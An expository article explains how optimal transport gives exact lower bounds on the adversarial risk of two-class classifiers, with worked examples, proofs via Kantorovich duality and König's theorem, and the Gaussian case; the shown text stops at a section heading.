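# Optimal transport lower bounds on achievable adversarial risk

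## The smallest error any classifier can have under attack

Adversarial risk is a classifier's error rate when an attacker alters its inputs. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if the attacker can turn examples of two classes into the same input, no classifier can label both correctly. Lower bounds on achievable adversarial risk measure this unavoidable part. Since 2019, researchers have derived them from optimal transport, the mathematical theory of how to move one distribution of mass onto another most efficiently. For two classes, the theory gives the smallest achievable error exactly.

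### The attacker and the budget

In a classification problem, labelled examples (x, y) are drawn from a probability distribution P, where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its class. A classifier h assigns a class to every input. The attacker acts at test time and does not interfere with the training of h. It knows x, y and h, and replaces x with another input x′. The classifier receives only x′ and should still output y.

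An attacker with no limit could replace one image with another, so every analysis fixes a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs the attacker may turn x into. N(x) is usually the ball of radius ε around x, where ε is the perturbation budget (some papers write β). N(x) can also represent other attacks. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also covers pixel erasure, which no distance describes.

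The two most common distances between images in the literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. With the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 has ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change but not the second, and an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows the second but not the first, so budgets in the two distances can't be compared as numbers.

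The attacked example keeps its original label. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, discuss both this convention and an alternative that compares the classifier's answer with the true class of x′, the perturbed input. Under the alternative, a classifier that reproduces the true labelling has zero risk at every budget, so the lower bound is always zero. Keeping the original label suits perturbations too small to change what an image shows. But if the budget is large enough to turn an image of a 3 into an image of a 7, classifying the new image correctly counts as an error, and a high lower bound may only mean that the budget is unreasonably large.

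### Robust risk and its minimum

The robust risk of a classifier h is its expected loss when the attacker replaces each input by the worst one in its neighbourhood:

R(h, ε) = E[ max of ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in N(x) ]

Here ℓ is the loss and the expectation runs over examples (x, y) from P. With the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(h, ε) is the share of examples that the attacker can get misclassified, and another name for it is robust error. The optimal robust risk is the smallest value that any classifier can reach:

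R*(ε) = inf of R(h, ε) over all measurable classifiers h

"Measurable" excludes only functions so irregular that one cannot assign probabilities to their decisions. For continuous distributions, the worst case over a ball can also fail to be measurable. Pydi and Jog avoid this problem by letting the attacker choose x′ at random and taking the supremum over all random strategies within the budget. The problem does not arise on a finite set of examples.

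Two equally likely classes of points lie on a line. Half of class A is at 0 and half at 4; half of class B is at 5 and half at 9. Without an attack, a classifier that answers A below 4.5 and B above it makes no errors. If an attacker can move each point by up to 1, the attacker can move both 4 and 5 to 4.5, where any label is wrong for one of them. Each of these two points accounts for a quarter of all examples, so every classifier errs on at least a quarter under attack. A classifier that answers A up to and including 5 and B above it achieves this minimum, because it errs only on the B examples at 5. The boundary at 4.5 has a robust risk of one half, because the attacker can push the 4s above it and the 5s below it. A classifier that always answers A has the same robust risk.

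The value 0 in this example is the Bayes error, R*(0), the smallest error without an attacker. It is positive when identical inputs occur with different labels. The value 1/4 is the optimal robust risk R*(1), and 1/2 is the robust risk R(h, 1) of one particular classifier, which might be a trained network. Whenever N(x) contains x itself, the three stand in a fixed order:

R*(0) ≤ R*(ε) ≤ R(h, ε)

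Dohmatob warns against confusing the optimal robust risk with the robust risk of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which does best when nobody attacks. In the example, the rule with its boundary at 4.5 is Bayes-optimal, but its robust risk is 1/2, twice the optimal value of 1/4. The attack raises the lowest achievable risk from 0 to 1/4, and no training can undo that. A better classifier could avoid the further rise from 1/4 to 1/2.

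### Hard and soft classifiers

A hard classifier gives each input one label, while a soft classifier gives the K classes probabilities h_1(x), …, h_K(x) that sum to 1. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the 0-1 loss to soft classifiers as 1 − h_y(x′), the total probability given to the wrong classes. This is the chance of error if the label is drawn at random from those probabilities and the attacker, who knows them, chooses x′ before the draw. Hard classifiers are the soft classifiers whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the minimum loss over soft classifiers is at most the minimum over hard ones.

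With two classes, deterministic (hard) and probabilistic (soft) classifiers have the same minimum robust risk. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, found that for any soft classifier, some hard one does at least as well. A threshold argument makes this plausible. Let p(x) be the probability that a soft classifier assigns to class 1, and define a hard classifier that answers 1 whenever p(x) ≥ t, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On an example of class 1, the attacker wins if some x′ in the neighbourhood has p(x′) < t. This happens with probability 1 minus the smallest p(x′), which is also the soft classifier's loss on that example under attack. On an example of class 2, both quantities equal the largest p(x′). The average robust risk of the hard classifiers therefore equals the robust risk of the soft one,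 and at least one threshold does no worse than the average. The argument needs a single number p(x) to threshold, so it does not extend to three or more classes, where soft classifiers can do strictly better than hard ones.

### Why the minimum binds every architecture

Every classifier in a narrower family, such as the linear classifiers or the functions a given network architecture can compute as its weights vary, is also a measurable function. The lowest adversarial risk within the family therefore cannot be below R*(ε), the lowest over all measurable functions. Dai and colleagues use this inclusion to extend the bound from soft classifiers to hard ones and to any fixed neural network architecture. The argument does not depend on how the classifier is trained. More data, longer training, or adversarial training (training a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss) can bring R(h, ε)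 closer to R*(ε) but never below it, and the same is true of future architectures.

No classifier can have adversarial risk below R*(ε), but a practical classifier may not be able to reach it. The function that attains the minimum may be one that no network of practical size can compute, or that no procedure can find from a finite sample. R*(ε) is also specific to one distribution, one neighbourhood and one loss, so anyone who changes the budget or the data has to recompute it.

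### Broken defences and the origin of the question

Researchers wanted such a bound because they could not tell how much of a classifier's error under attack was avoidable. Even R(h, ε) is hard to determine for a large network, since an exhaustive search of the ball around each image is infeasible. Researchers instead run an attack algorithm and count its successes, and the count is too low whenever a stronger attack exists. Many defences looked good only for this reason. As *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* recounts, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defences merely obscured the gradients that attack algorithms follow, and circumvented most of the defences then available; Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020. When a defence was broken, its designers might have fallen short of what was possible, or the data and the perturbation budget might have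 allowed nothing much better.

Much of the earlier theory, as Dohmatob summarises the literature, derived the existence of adversarial examples from ordinary test error. It showed that for certain high-dimensional distributions, if a classifier makes any errors on clean inputs, nearly every input is close to a misclassified point. These results do not apply to a classifier with no clean errors, and networks make almost none on simple image tasks.

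Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed that for any distribution with two equally likely classes, an optimal transport cost between the classes determines the smallest error any classifier can have under attack, and that some classifier attains it. This bound can be positive even when some classifier makes no errors on clean data, as in the line example. They then computed the bound on pairs of image classes and compared it with the performance of adversarially trained networks. In December 2019, Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof of a similar result and framed the question as how much error an attacker adds that no algorithm can remove. In 2020, Dohmatob extended the lower bound to a broader range of attacks. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends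 this work to more than two classes and to losses other than the error rate, and *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses optimal transport to prove central limit theorems.

### Moving mass at the least cost

Optimal transport goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge posed a problem that *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) restates as how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch at the least cost. Monge required all the sand at one place to go to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich later allowed it to be split among several destinations.

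Suppose there are two places, u and v. A distribution P puts mass 0.7 at u and 0.3 at v; the target Q wants 0.4 at u and 0.6 at v. No plan that keeps each pile whole can do this. A coupling can. It is a joint distribution whose two marginals are P and Q, and here it amounts to a table of four numbers that records how much mass goes from each place to each place. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, works out all couplings of this size. Once one fixes the mass s that stays at u, the row and column sums force the rest:

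| | to u | to v | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from u | s | 0.7 − s | 0.7 |
| from v | 0.4 − s | s − 0.1 | 0.3 |
| total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No entry may be negative, so s lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If moving a unit of mass costs 1 and leaving it in place costs nothing, the plan costs (0.7 − s) + (0.4 − s) = 1.1 − 2s, which is smallest at s = 0.4. That plan leaves 0.4 at u and 0.3 at v and moves the remaining 0.3 from u to v, so the optimal transport cost is 0.3. In general, the optimal transport cost is the minimum of the expected cost E[c(X, Y)] over all couplings of P and Q. For finitely many points, finding it is a linear program, a minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints.

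Kantorovich duality provides a way to certify that no cheaper plan exists. Imagine a haulier who buys sand at price f(x) where it lies and sells it at price g(y) where someone needs it, under the rule that the margin on any route may not exceed the cost of that route:

g(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y) for all x and y

The functions f and g are the potentials. Averaging the inequality over any coupling shows that the haulier's margin, E[g(Y)] − E[f(X)], cannot exceed the cost of that coupling. If both prices are 0 at u and 1 at v, all four routes satisfy the inequality and the margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Since there is also a plan that costs 0.3, no plan can cost less and no prices can give a larger margin. Kantorovich's 1942 theorem, set out in *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), is that the largest margin equals the smallest cost under mild conditions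 on the spaces and the cost function. For finitely many points, it reduces to linear programming duality.

The cost of 1 whenever two points differ has a special meaning. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference P(S) − Q(S) over all sets S, here 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 with S = {u}. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that it always equals the optimal transport cost for this choice of c. The distance also fixes the Bayes error of two equally likely classes:

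R*(0) = (1 − TV(P, Q)) / 2

In the example, the best classifier answers P at u and Q at v. It errs on 0.3 of class P and 0.4 of class Q, so its average error is 0.35, which is (1 − 0.3)/2. The optimal coupling leaves mass 0.7 in place, and this mass pairs examples from different classes that are identical as inputs. A hard classifier gets exactly one example in each such pair wrong, so its average error is at least 0.7/2 = 0.35. An attacker can create more such pairs, because the two examples then only need to be close enough for the attacker to make them identical.

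## Why the best two-class robust error is a transport cost

Two examples of different classes are in conflict when their neighbourhoods share a point. Under attack, every hard classifier errs on at least one of them. A transport cost that is zero exactly for conflicting inputs turns this observation into a bound:

c(x, x′) = 0 if N(x) and N(x′) share a point, and 1 otherwise

Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of inputs in two equally likely classes, and let C be the optimal transport cost between them under c. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is that

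R*(ε) = (1 − C) / 2

When C is low, the optimal transport plan pairs most class A examples with class B examples that the attacker can make identical to them, so the unavoidable error is high. If the attacker can change nothing, c is 1 whenever two inputs differ, C is the total variation distance, and the formula gives the Bayes error. If C = 0, the optimal robust risk is 1/2, which a classifier can achieve by always answering A.

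The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions, but it does require some regularity of the input space and the attack. The space must be Polish, meaning that some metric makes it complete and separable, as with ℝ^d and every finite set. Each N(x) must be non-empty and closed. N must also be upper hemicontinuous, meaning that any open set containing N(x) also contains N(x′) for every x′ close enough to x. Closed balls of a fixed radius in ℝ^d meet these conditions. The conditions ensure that two inputs that are not in conflict stay out of conflict after any small enough shift. This makes c lower semicontinuous, and for such costs an optimal transport plan always exists. With open balls, c is not lower semicontinuous, because two inputs exactly 2ε apart are not in conflict while any closer pair is.

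### The threshold at 2ε

When N(x) is a ball of radius ε in a normed space, two inputs are in conflict exactly when their distance is at most 2ε. If their balls share a point, the triangle inequality implies that the inputs are at most 2ε apart. Conversely, if they are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies in both balls. The cost c is therefore 1 for distances above 2ε and 0 otherwise. The factor of 2 appears because the attacker can move examples of both classes.

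The midpoint must be a possible input. If pixels take only whole-number values and ε = 1.5, the values 0 and 3 are 2ε apart, but the attacker can bring them no closer than 1 and 2. Attacks that do not come from a norm have their own thresholds. An attacker who can set any k pixels to new values creates a conflict between two images that differ in up to 2k pixels. An attacker who can only blank out k pixels must blank out the same pixels in both images, so a conflict requires that the images differ in at most k.

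Dohmatob puts the threshold for distance-based attacks at ε instead of 2ε. This counts only the pairs in which the attacker can turn one example into the other, and it misses pairs in which both examples must move to reach a common point. If class A sits at 0, class B at 1, and the budget is 0.6, the attacker can move everything to 0.5, so R* = 1/2. The bound with threshold ε is 0, because the two points are more than 0.6 apart. It is still a valid lower bound, since it counts only pairs that are in conflict, but it can be far too low.

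C generalises the total variation distance, but it is not a distance between distributions because it violates the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog show this with point masses at 0, 2ε and 4ε. The cost is 0 between the first and second and between the second and third, but 1 between the first and third. This happens because an input can be in conflict with two others that are too far apart to be in conflict with each other.

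### Why no classifier can do better

Take any classifier h. Let S_A be the set of inputs x for which h answers A everywhere in N(x), and let S_B be the corresponding set for B. The attacker cannot get an A example misclassified if it lies in S_A, and can otherwise. The same holds for B examples and S_B, so

R(h, ε) = 1 − [P_A(S_A) + P_B(S_B)] / 2

An input in S_A cannot be in conflict with an input in S_B, because h would have to give their shared point both labels. It follows that, for all x and x′,

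1[x ∈ S_A] + 1[x′ ∈ S_B] ≤ 1 + c(x, x′)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging both sides over any coupling of P_A and P_B gives

P_A(S_A) + P_B(S_B) ≤ 1 + E[c(X, X′)]

The left-hand side is 2 − 2R(h, ε), so the robust risk is at least (1 − E[c(X, X′)]) / 2. This holds for every coupling, and the one that minimizes E[c(X, X′)] gives the bound (1 − C)/2. A suboptimal coupling gives a valid but weaker lower bound.

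The same inequality can be written in terms of the potentials, which are the haulier's prices in Kantorovich duality. Let f(x) be 0 on S_A and 1 elsewhere, and let g(x′) be 1 on S_B and 0 elsewhere. The inequality then becomes g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′), the condition for f and g to be admissible potentials. Every classifier therefore corresponds to a pair of potentials, and their margin, E[g(X′)] − E[f(X)], equals 1 − 2R(h, ε). This margin cannot exceed C, so the robust risk is at least (1 − C)/2.

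### Eight points on a line

Suppose class A has one example each at 0, 2, 4 and 9, class B has one each at 1, 3, 3.5 and 12, and all eight are equally likely. Without an attack, some classifier makes no errors, since no two points coincide. With a budget of 0.6, examples of different classes conflict when they are at most 1.2 apart. An optimal plan pairs the examples of A with those of B as follows.

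| Class A | Class B | Distance | Cost | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 | 1 | out of reach |

Three of the four pairs have zero cost, so this plan's transport cost is 1/4. No plan can have a lower cost, because the A example at 9 conflicts with no example from the other class. So C = 1/4 and R* = (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8, or three errors among the eight examples.

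A classifier can achieve this by accepting errors on the B examples at 1 and 3 and the A example at 4. It labels points below 2.75 as A, points from 2.75 to 6 as B, points from 6 to 10.5 as A, and points above 10.5 as B. The A examples at 0, 2 and 9 and the B examples at 3.5 and 12 are then all more than 0.6 from any region with the wrong label. The B example at 3 is classified correctly without an attack, but the attacker can move it to 2.4, where it is labeled A.

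For finite datasets, the theorem is a statement about graphs. The conflict graph has a vertex for every example and an edge for every pair in conflict. Here it is a single path, 0–1–2–3–4–3.5, plus the isolated vertices 9 and 12. A matching is a set of edges, no two of which share a vertex, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. The examples that a classifier gets wrong under attack form a vertex cover, since at least one end of every edge must be wrong. Conversely, removing a vertex cover leaves no conflicts, so some classifier can label the whole neighbourhood of every remaining example correctly. The smallest number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

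Every matching gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest vertex cover, because a cover needs a separate vertex for each edge in the matching. By König's theorem, the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size in any bipartite graph, meaning one whose edges all run between two groups of vertices. The conflict graph of two classes is always bipartite. With n examples in each class and a largest matching of M pairs, the optimal transport cost is C = 1 − M/n and the best robust error is R* = M/(2n). Bhagoji and colleagues describe their theorem as essentially equivalent to König's in the finite case, and they use a matching algorithm to compute the bound on image data.

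The matching must be the largest possible, and a greedy search may not find it. If the search first pairs A at 2 with B at 1 and A at 4 with B at 3, then A at 0 and B at 3.5 have no free partner. These two pairs prove only that there are at least two errors among the eight examples. Exchanging partners along the path from 0 to 3.5 pairs 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 3.5, which gives three pairs instead of two.

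The smallest vertex cover, and with it the best classifier, need not be unique. This example has four covers of size three. One consists of the B examples at 1, 3 and 3.5, another consists of the A examples at 0, 2 and 4, and the other two contain examples from both classes.

### Why some classifier does as well

The lower bound needs no change for continuous distributions, but König's theorem needs a replacement. Kantorovich duality provides potentials f and g whose margin is arbitrarily close to C. These potentials can take any real values, but they need to be 0 or 1 to define a classifier.

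A threshold argument like the one for soft classifiers closes this gap. Since c is at most 1, g(x′) ≤ f(x) + 1 for all x and x′. Adding the same constant to both functions changes neither the margin nor the condition g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′), so we can assume that the infimum of f is 0, which makes g at most 1. Replacing negative values of g with 0 and values of f above 1 with 1 preserves the condition and cannot reduce the margin. Both functions now lie between 0 and 1.

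We can draw a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace each function by 1 where it is at least t and by 0 elsewhere. If x and x′ are in conflict, then g(x′) ≤ f(x), so f(x) reaches the threshold whenever g(x′) does. If they are not in conflict, the cost of 1 permits any combination of zeros and ones. The new functions are therefore admissible for every t. Their margin, averaged over t, equals the original margin, so at least one threshold gives a margin at least as large as the original.

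From such potentials one can read off a classifier. Let U be the set where f = 0 and V the set where g = 1. For x in U and x′ in V, the difference g(x′) − f(x) is 1, so the cost is 1 and the two are not in conflict. The classifier answers A on the neighbourhoods of all points in U, and B everywhere else. It classifies every A example in U correctly under attack, and also every B example in V, whose neighbourhood does not touch the region labelled A. Its robust risk is at most

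[1 − P_A(U) + 1 − P_B(V)] / 2 = (1 − margin) / 2

The margin can be arbitrarily close to C, so no number above (1 − C)/2 is a lower bound on the robust error of all classifiers. Together with the first half of the proof, this gives the theorem, provided the sets involved are measurable.

Bhagoji and colleagues construct the potentials from an optimal transport plan instead. An optimal plan is cyclically monotone, which means that no group of paired inputs can lower its total cost by exchanging partners in a cycle. The first set of chains starts with the A inputs that the plan pairs at cost 1. It adds every B input in conflict with one of them, then every A input that the plan pairs with those B inputs at cost 0, and so on. A second set starts in the same way from the B inputs that the plan pairs at cost 1. No A input in the first set can be in conflict with a B input in the second, because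 exchanging partners along the two chains would then reduce the number of cost-1 pairs from two to at most one, which contradicts cyclical monotonicity.

The A inputs in the first set therefore never conflict with the B inputs in the second, so we can define potentials with values 0 and 1 whose difference equals the cost on every pair the plan uses. Their margin is exactly C, so some classifier attains the minimum. In the example on the line, the plan's only pair with nonzero cost is 9 and 12. Neither conflicts with any other input, so the chains stop immediately. Starting from 12 gives the classifier that allows errors on B at 1, 3 and 3.5, and starting from 9 gives the one that allows errors on A at 0, 2 and 4.

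Pydi and Jog need much less work because they start from Strassen's theorem, which is Kantorovich duality for costs of this kind with the potentials already reduced to sets. For balls in ℝ^d, it gives

C = sup of P_B(T) − P_A(T^2ε) over all closed sets T

where T^2ε is the set of points within 2ε of T. A classifier that answers B on a closed set S is correct under attack on the B examples whose whole ball lies in S. Call the set of such points S⁻, and let S⁺ be the set of points within ε of S, where the A examples are vulnerable. The robust risk is then

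(1 − [P_B(S⁻) − P_A(S⁺)]) / 2

It remains to show that the two differences have the same supremum. Given a classifier's set S, take T = S⁻. Every point within ε of S⁻ is in S, so every point within 2ε of S⁻ is in S⁺, and P_B(T) − P_A(T^2ε) is at least the classifier's difference. Given a closed set T, let the classifier answer B within ε of T. Then S⁻ contains T and S⁺ equals T^2ε, so the classifier's difference is at least P_B(T) − P_A(T^2ε).

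The second step also shows that a good classifier protects class B in some part T of the input space by answering B everywhere within distance ε of T. Bhagoji and colleagues allow general neighbourhoods and all measurable classifiers, while Pydi and Jog work with balls and with classifiers that answer one of the labels on a closed set. Pydi and Jog point out that allowing fewer classifiers could have raised the minimum, and they prove that it does not. Dohmatob also applies Strassen's theorem, but to a general relation between inputs. If the relation is "in conflict", the set of inputs in conflict with some point of T replaces T^2ε, and the formula also covers attacks that cannot be described by a distance.

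### The attacker's optimal strategy

R* is defined for an attacker who knows the classifier and reacts to it. An attacker can use the transport plan to force the same error without knowing the classifier. For every pair that the plan matches at zero transport cost, the attacker moves both examples to a shared point, and leaves all other examples where they are. In the example on the line, this sends 0 and 1 to 0.5, 2 and 3 to 2.5, and 4 and 3.5 to 3.75. The attacked classes then share three quarters of their mass, so their total variation distance is 1/4 and the Bayes error of the attacked problem is 3/8. Every classifier errs on at least that share of the attacked examples, even if its designer knew the attacker's plan in advance.

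No fixed attack can force a larger error on every classifier. Suppose an attack moves P_A to P̃_A and P_B to P̃_B. Bhagoji and colleagues join three couplings: from each A example to its attacked version, from there to an attacked B example by the best total variation coupling, and back to the original B example. Whenever the two attacked versions coincide, the original examples are in conflict and cost nothing to pair. The resulting plan costs at most TV(P̃_A, P̃_B), so C cannot be larger than that. With the midpoint construction for the other direction, this gives

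C = smallest TV(P̃_A, P̃_B) that an attacker with budget ε can achieve

Dohmatob proves this formula for distances that have midpoints, and states it for an attacker with half the budget because the threshold is different. Optimal transport thus gives the value of a game in which the order of play does not matter. Even when committing first, the classifier can keep the error to at most R*, and the attacker can force it to be at least R*.

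An attacker who commits first may have to choose some moves at random. In an example adapted from Dohmatob, class A has mass 1/3 at each of −2, 0 and 2, class B has mass 1/2 at each of −2 and 2, and the budget is 1. The best transport plan splits class A's mass at 0 and sends half of it each way. Every pair is then within a distance of 2, so C = 0 and R* = 1/2. The attacker moves an A example at 0 to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and moves B examples from −2 to −1 and from 2 to 1 with probability 1/3. Without randomization, the total variation distance between the attacked distributions cannot fall below 1/6, and the attack guarantees an error of only 5/12. Dohmatob shows that this difference disappears when both distributions have densities.

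Dohmatob concludes from the formula that practitioners should train normally on adversarially altered data instead of using adversarial training. The equal minimum values do not justify this, because a classifier that is optimal on the altered data may be vulnerable to a different attack. On the line, a classifier that answers A at 0.5, B at 2.5 and A at 3.75, and is correct at 9 and 12, has the minimum error of 3/8 against the midpoint attack. An attacker who knows this classifier can make it misclassify B at 1, A at 2 and B at 3.5. The attacker can also make it misclassify either B at 3 or A at 4, because their neighbourhoods overlap between 3.4 and 3.6 and the classifier can give only one answer at each point there, so its robust risk is at least 1/2.

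If the attacker can make the two classes identical, no classifier can do better than a constant answer. Pydi and Jog express this condition with the ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞, the smallest δ for which some coupling moves almost all mass by at most δ. C is zero, and R* is 1/2, exactly when W∞(P_A, P_B) ≤ 2ε. For the eight points, this distance is 3, because the A example nearest to the B example at 12 is at 9. A constant answer is therefore optimal for any budget ε of 1.5 or more.

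Pydi and Jog also derive a bound from the ordinary p-Wasserstein distance W_p, which is the p-th root of the smallest expected p-th power of the distance that mass has to travel. Since c(x, x′) is at most (d(x, x′)/2ε)^p,

R*(ε) ≥ [1 − (W_p(P_A, P_B) / 2ε)^p] / 2

They consider such bounds often too loose for practical use. In the example, W_1 is 1.375, so at a budget of 1.5 the bound is about 0.27, while R* is 0.5. At a budget of 0.6, the bound is negative. The average distance gives more weight to pairs that are farther apart, even though all pairs more than 2ε apart are equally safe from the attacker.

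### Classes of unequal frequency

The formula (1 − C)/2 assumes that both classes are equally likely. A version without this assumption replaces couplings with partial couplings, which may leave some of the mass unpaired. Let μ_A and μ_B be the class distributions scaled by their frequencies, so that their total masses add up to 1. Then

R*(ε) = largest mass that a partial coupling of μ_A and μ_B can place on conflicting pairs

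The lower bound follows as before, since every classifier errs on at least one point in each matched pair. The formula agrees with the theorem for equal class frequencies because, by a lemma of Dohmatob, C is 1 minus the largest share of the two class distributions that a partial coupling can match in conflict. Pairing the leftover mass arbitrarily completes any partial plan, at a transport cost of at most 1.

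*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* identifies the general two-class problem as optimal partial transport, which Caffarelli and McCann introduced. The problem is to minimise the integral of c̄(x, x′) − 1 over partial couplings, where c̄ is the attacker's total cost of bringing x and x′ to the same point. Matching a pair therefore lowers the objective only when c̄ is below 1. For an attacker with a fixed budget, c̄ is zero for pairs in conflict and infinite for all others, so the optimal plan matches as much conflicting mass as possible and nothing else. As in the balanced case, the plan also yields an optimal attack, which moves both points of each matched pair to a common point that minimises their total cost.

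Suppose class A makes up 80% of the data in the line example and class B 20%. Each A example then has mass 0.2 and each B example 0.05. The three B examples at 1, 3 and 3.5 can be matched in full, so R* = 0.15. Of the four classifiers that were equally good before, only the one that gives up on these three B examples remains optimal. The classifier that gives up on B at 1, B at 3 and A at 4 now has a robust risk of 0.3. In general, R* cannot exceed the frequency of the rarer class, because a classifier can always predict the more common class. A low bound on unbalanced data may therefore reflect the class frequencies more than the attacker.

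Caffarelli and McCann showed how to turn a partial transport problem into an ordinary one by adding an isolated point that absorbs the surplus mass. In the example, this point adds 0.6 to class B, and pairing anything with it costs 1. The optimal cost is then 0.65, which is the A mass that has no conflicting partner. Subtracting it from 0.8 gives 0.15 again.

### What transport adds to matching

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Bhagoji and colleagues believed that such a result "could have also been shown outside the optimal transport framework", perhaps with less notation. This is true for a finite dataset, where König's theorem is enough. The lower bound is elementary even for continuous distributions, because proving it only requires a way of pairing examples. The difficult part is showing that some classifier reaches the bound when there are infinitely many inputs.

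Another reviewer found that the submitted proof had not done this. It relied on a "separability condition", which the reviewer showed forced all the probability onto countably many points. The reviewer also noted that the lower bound held without the condition. The later version of the paper replaces it with the conditions on the input space and the neighbourhoods, which allow continuous distributions.

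The continuous theorem does not follow from matching ever larger samples, because the matching bound can converge to the wrong value. For example, if the two classes have overlapping normal distributions and the attacker has no budget, the Bayes error is positive. But no two points in a random sample coincide, so the conflict graph has no edges and the matching bound is zero at every sample size. A coupling of the distributions themselves gives the correct value because it can leave their shared mass in place.

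The same problem can arise with a positive budget when distances are close to the threshold. If class A is at 0 and class B is at 2ε + 1/n, the optimal robust risk is 0 for every n, but it is 1/2 for the limiting positions, 0 and 2ε. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* has a similar example with three classes, in which the risk is 1/3 throughout the sequence and 2/3 at the limit. A theorem about finite sets therefore does not extend to continuous distributions simply by taking limits, whereas duality applies to them directly.

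Duality also gives a way to solve continuous problems that no algorithm could solve by listing examples. Pydi and Jog propose a coupling, whose cost is an upper bound on C, and a classifier, whose margin is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, both the coupling and the classifier are optimal, regardless of how they were found.

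## Distributions for which the bound can be solved by hand

Solving a continuous problem by hand means finding a coupling and a classifier that give the same value for R*. In the cases that Pydi and Jog solve, the best classifier is easy to guess, and most of the work is finding a coupling that gives the same value.

### Two Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for two equally likely Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. Class A has mean μ, class B has mean −μ, and both have covariance matrix Σ. The attacker may add any vector in εK to an input, where K is a closed convex set symmetric about the origin, such as the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ unit ball.

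The coupling, "translate and pair in place", starts from an attack that subtracts one vector z in εK from every A example and adds it to every B example. The attacked classes are still Gaussian, but their means are μ − z and −(μ − z). Where the two attacked distributions overlap, the coupling pairs A and B examples that the attack moves to the same point. The original examples in such a pair differ by 2z, so they are in conflict and their transport cost is 0. All other pairs have a cost of at most 1.

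Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and let ‖y‖_Σ = √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y), the length of y measured in standard deviations of the data. Two Gaussians with means y and −y and covariance Σ share a mass of 2Q(‖y‖_Σ). Every permitted z therefore gives the lower bound R*(ε) ≥ Q(‖μ − z‖_Σ), and the best z solves a convex program:

minimise ‖y‖_Σ subject to y + z = μ and z in εK

The program splits μ into a part z that the attacker erases and a remainder y that still separates the classes. The program's minimum is α*.

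A linear classifier matches this bound. Suppose it answers A when wᵀx > 0 and B otherwise. The attacker can lower wᵀx on an A example by at most ε·s(w), where s(w) is the largest value of wᵀv over v in K. Since wᵀx is normal with mean wᵀμ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), the robust risk is

R(h, ε) = Q( [wᵀμ − ε·s(w)] / √(wᵀΣw) )

Now take w = Σ⁻¹y, where y is the remainder from the convex program. Because z is the point of εK closest to μ in the norm ‖·‖_Σ, no point of εK has a larger product with w than z has, so ε·s(w) = wᵀz. The numerator is then wᵀ(μ − z) = wᵀy = ‖y‖_Σ², the denominator is ‖y‖_Σ, and their ratio is α*. Hence

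R*(ε) = Q(α*)

and no classifier of any kind, however large a network, does better than this linear one. If μ itself lies in εK, then α* = 0: the attacker can make the two classes identical, and a constant answer is optimal.

The optimal attack here shifts every example of a class by the same vector, regardless of the classifier. In 2020, Dohmatob used such shifts to bound the risk of every classifier on other distributions too, and connected them with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' earlier "universal" perturbations, which are single small vectors that fool a network on many images.

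### When one classifier is best at every budget

The solution is simplest when the attacker's distance matches the shape of the noise, so that K is the unit ball of ‖·‖_Σ. The point of εK closest to μ then lies on the line from the origin to μ, and α* = ‖μ‖_Σ − ε. At every budget, the remainder y points in the direction of μ, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

The most familiar case has an ℓ2 attacker and identity covariance. The best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the means. If ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the optimal risk rises from Q(2), or 2.3%, without an attack to Q(1), or 15.9%, at a budget of 1. The same classifier attains both risks, so choosing the most robust classifier does not reduce clean accuracy here.

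This changes when the two norms differ. For an ℓ∞ attacker and identity covariance, the convex program treats each coordinate separately and moves μ_i towards zero by up to ε:

y_i = μ_i − ε if μ_i > ε, y_i = μ_i + ε if μ_i < −ε, and y_i = 0 otherwise

α* is the Euclidean length of y, and the optimal weights are w = y. The classifier ignores every coordinate in which the class means lie within ε of zero, because the attacker can erase the difference there completely.

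### A hundred weak features and a strong one

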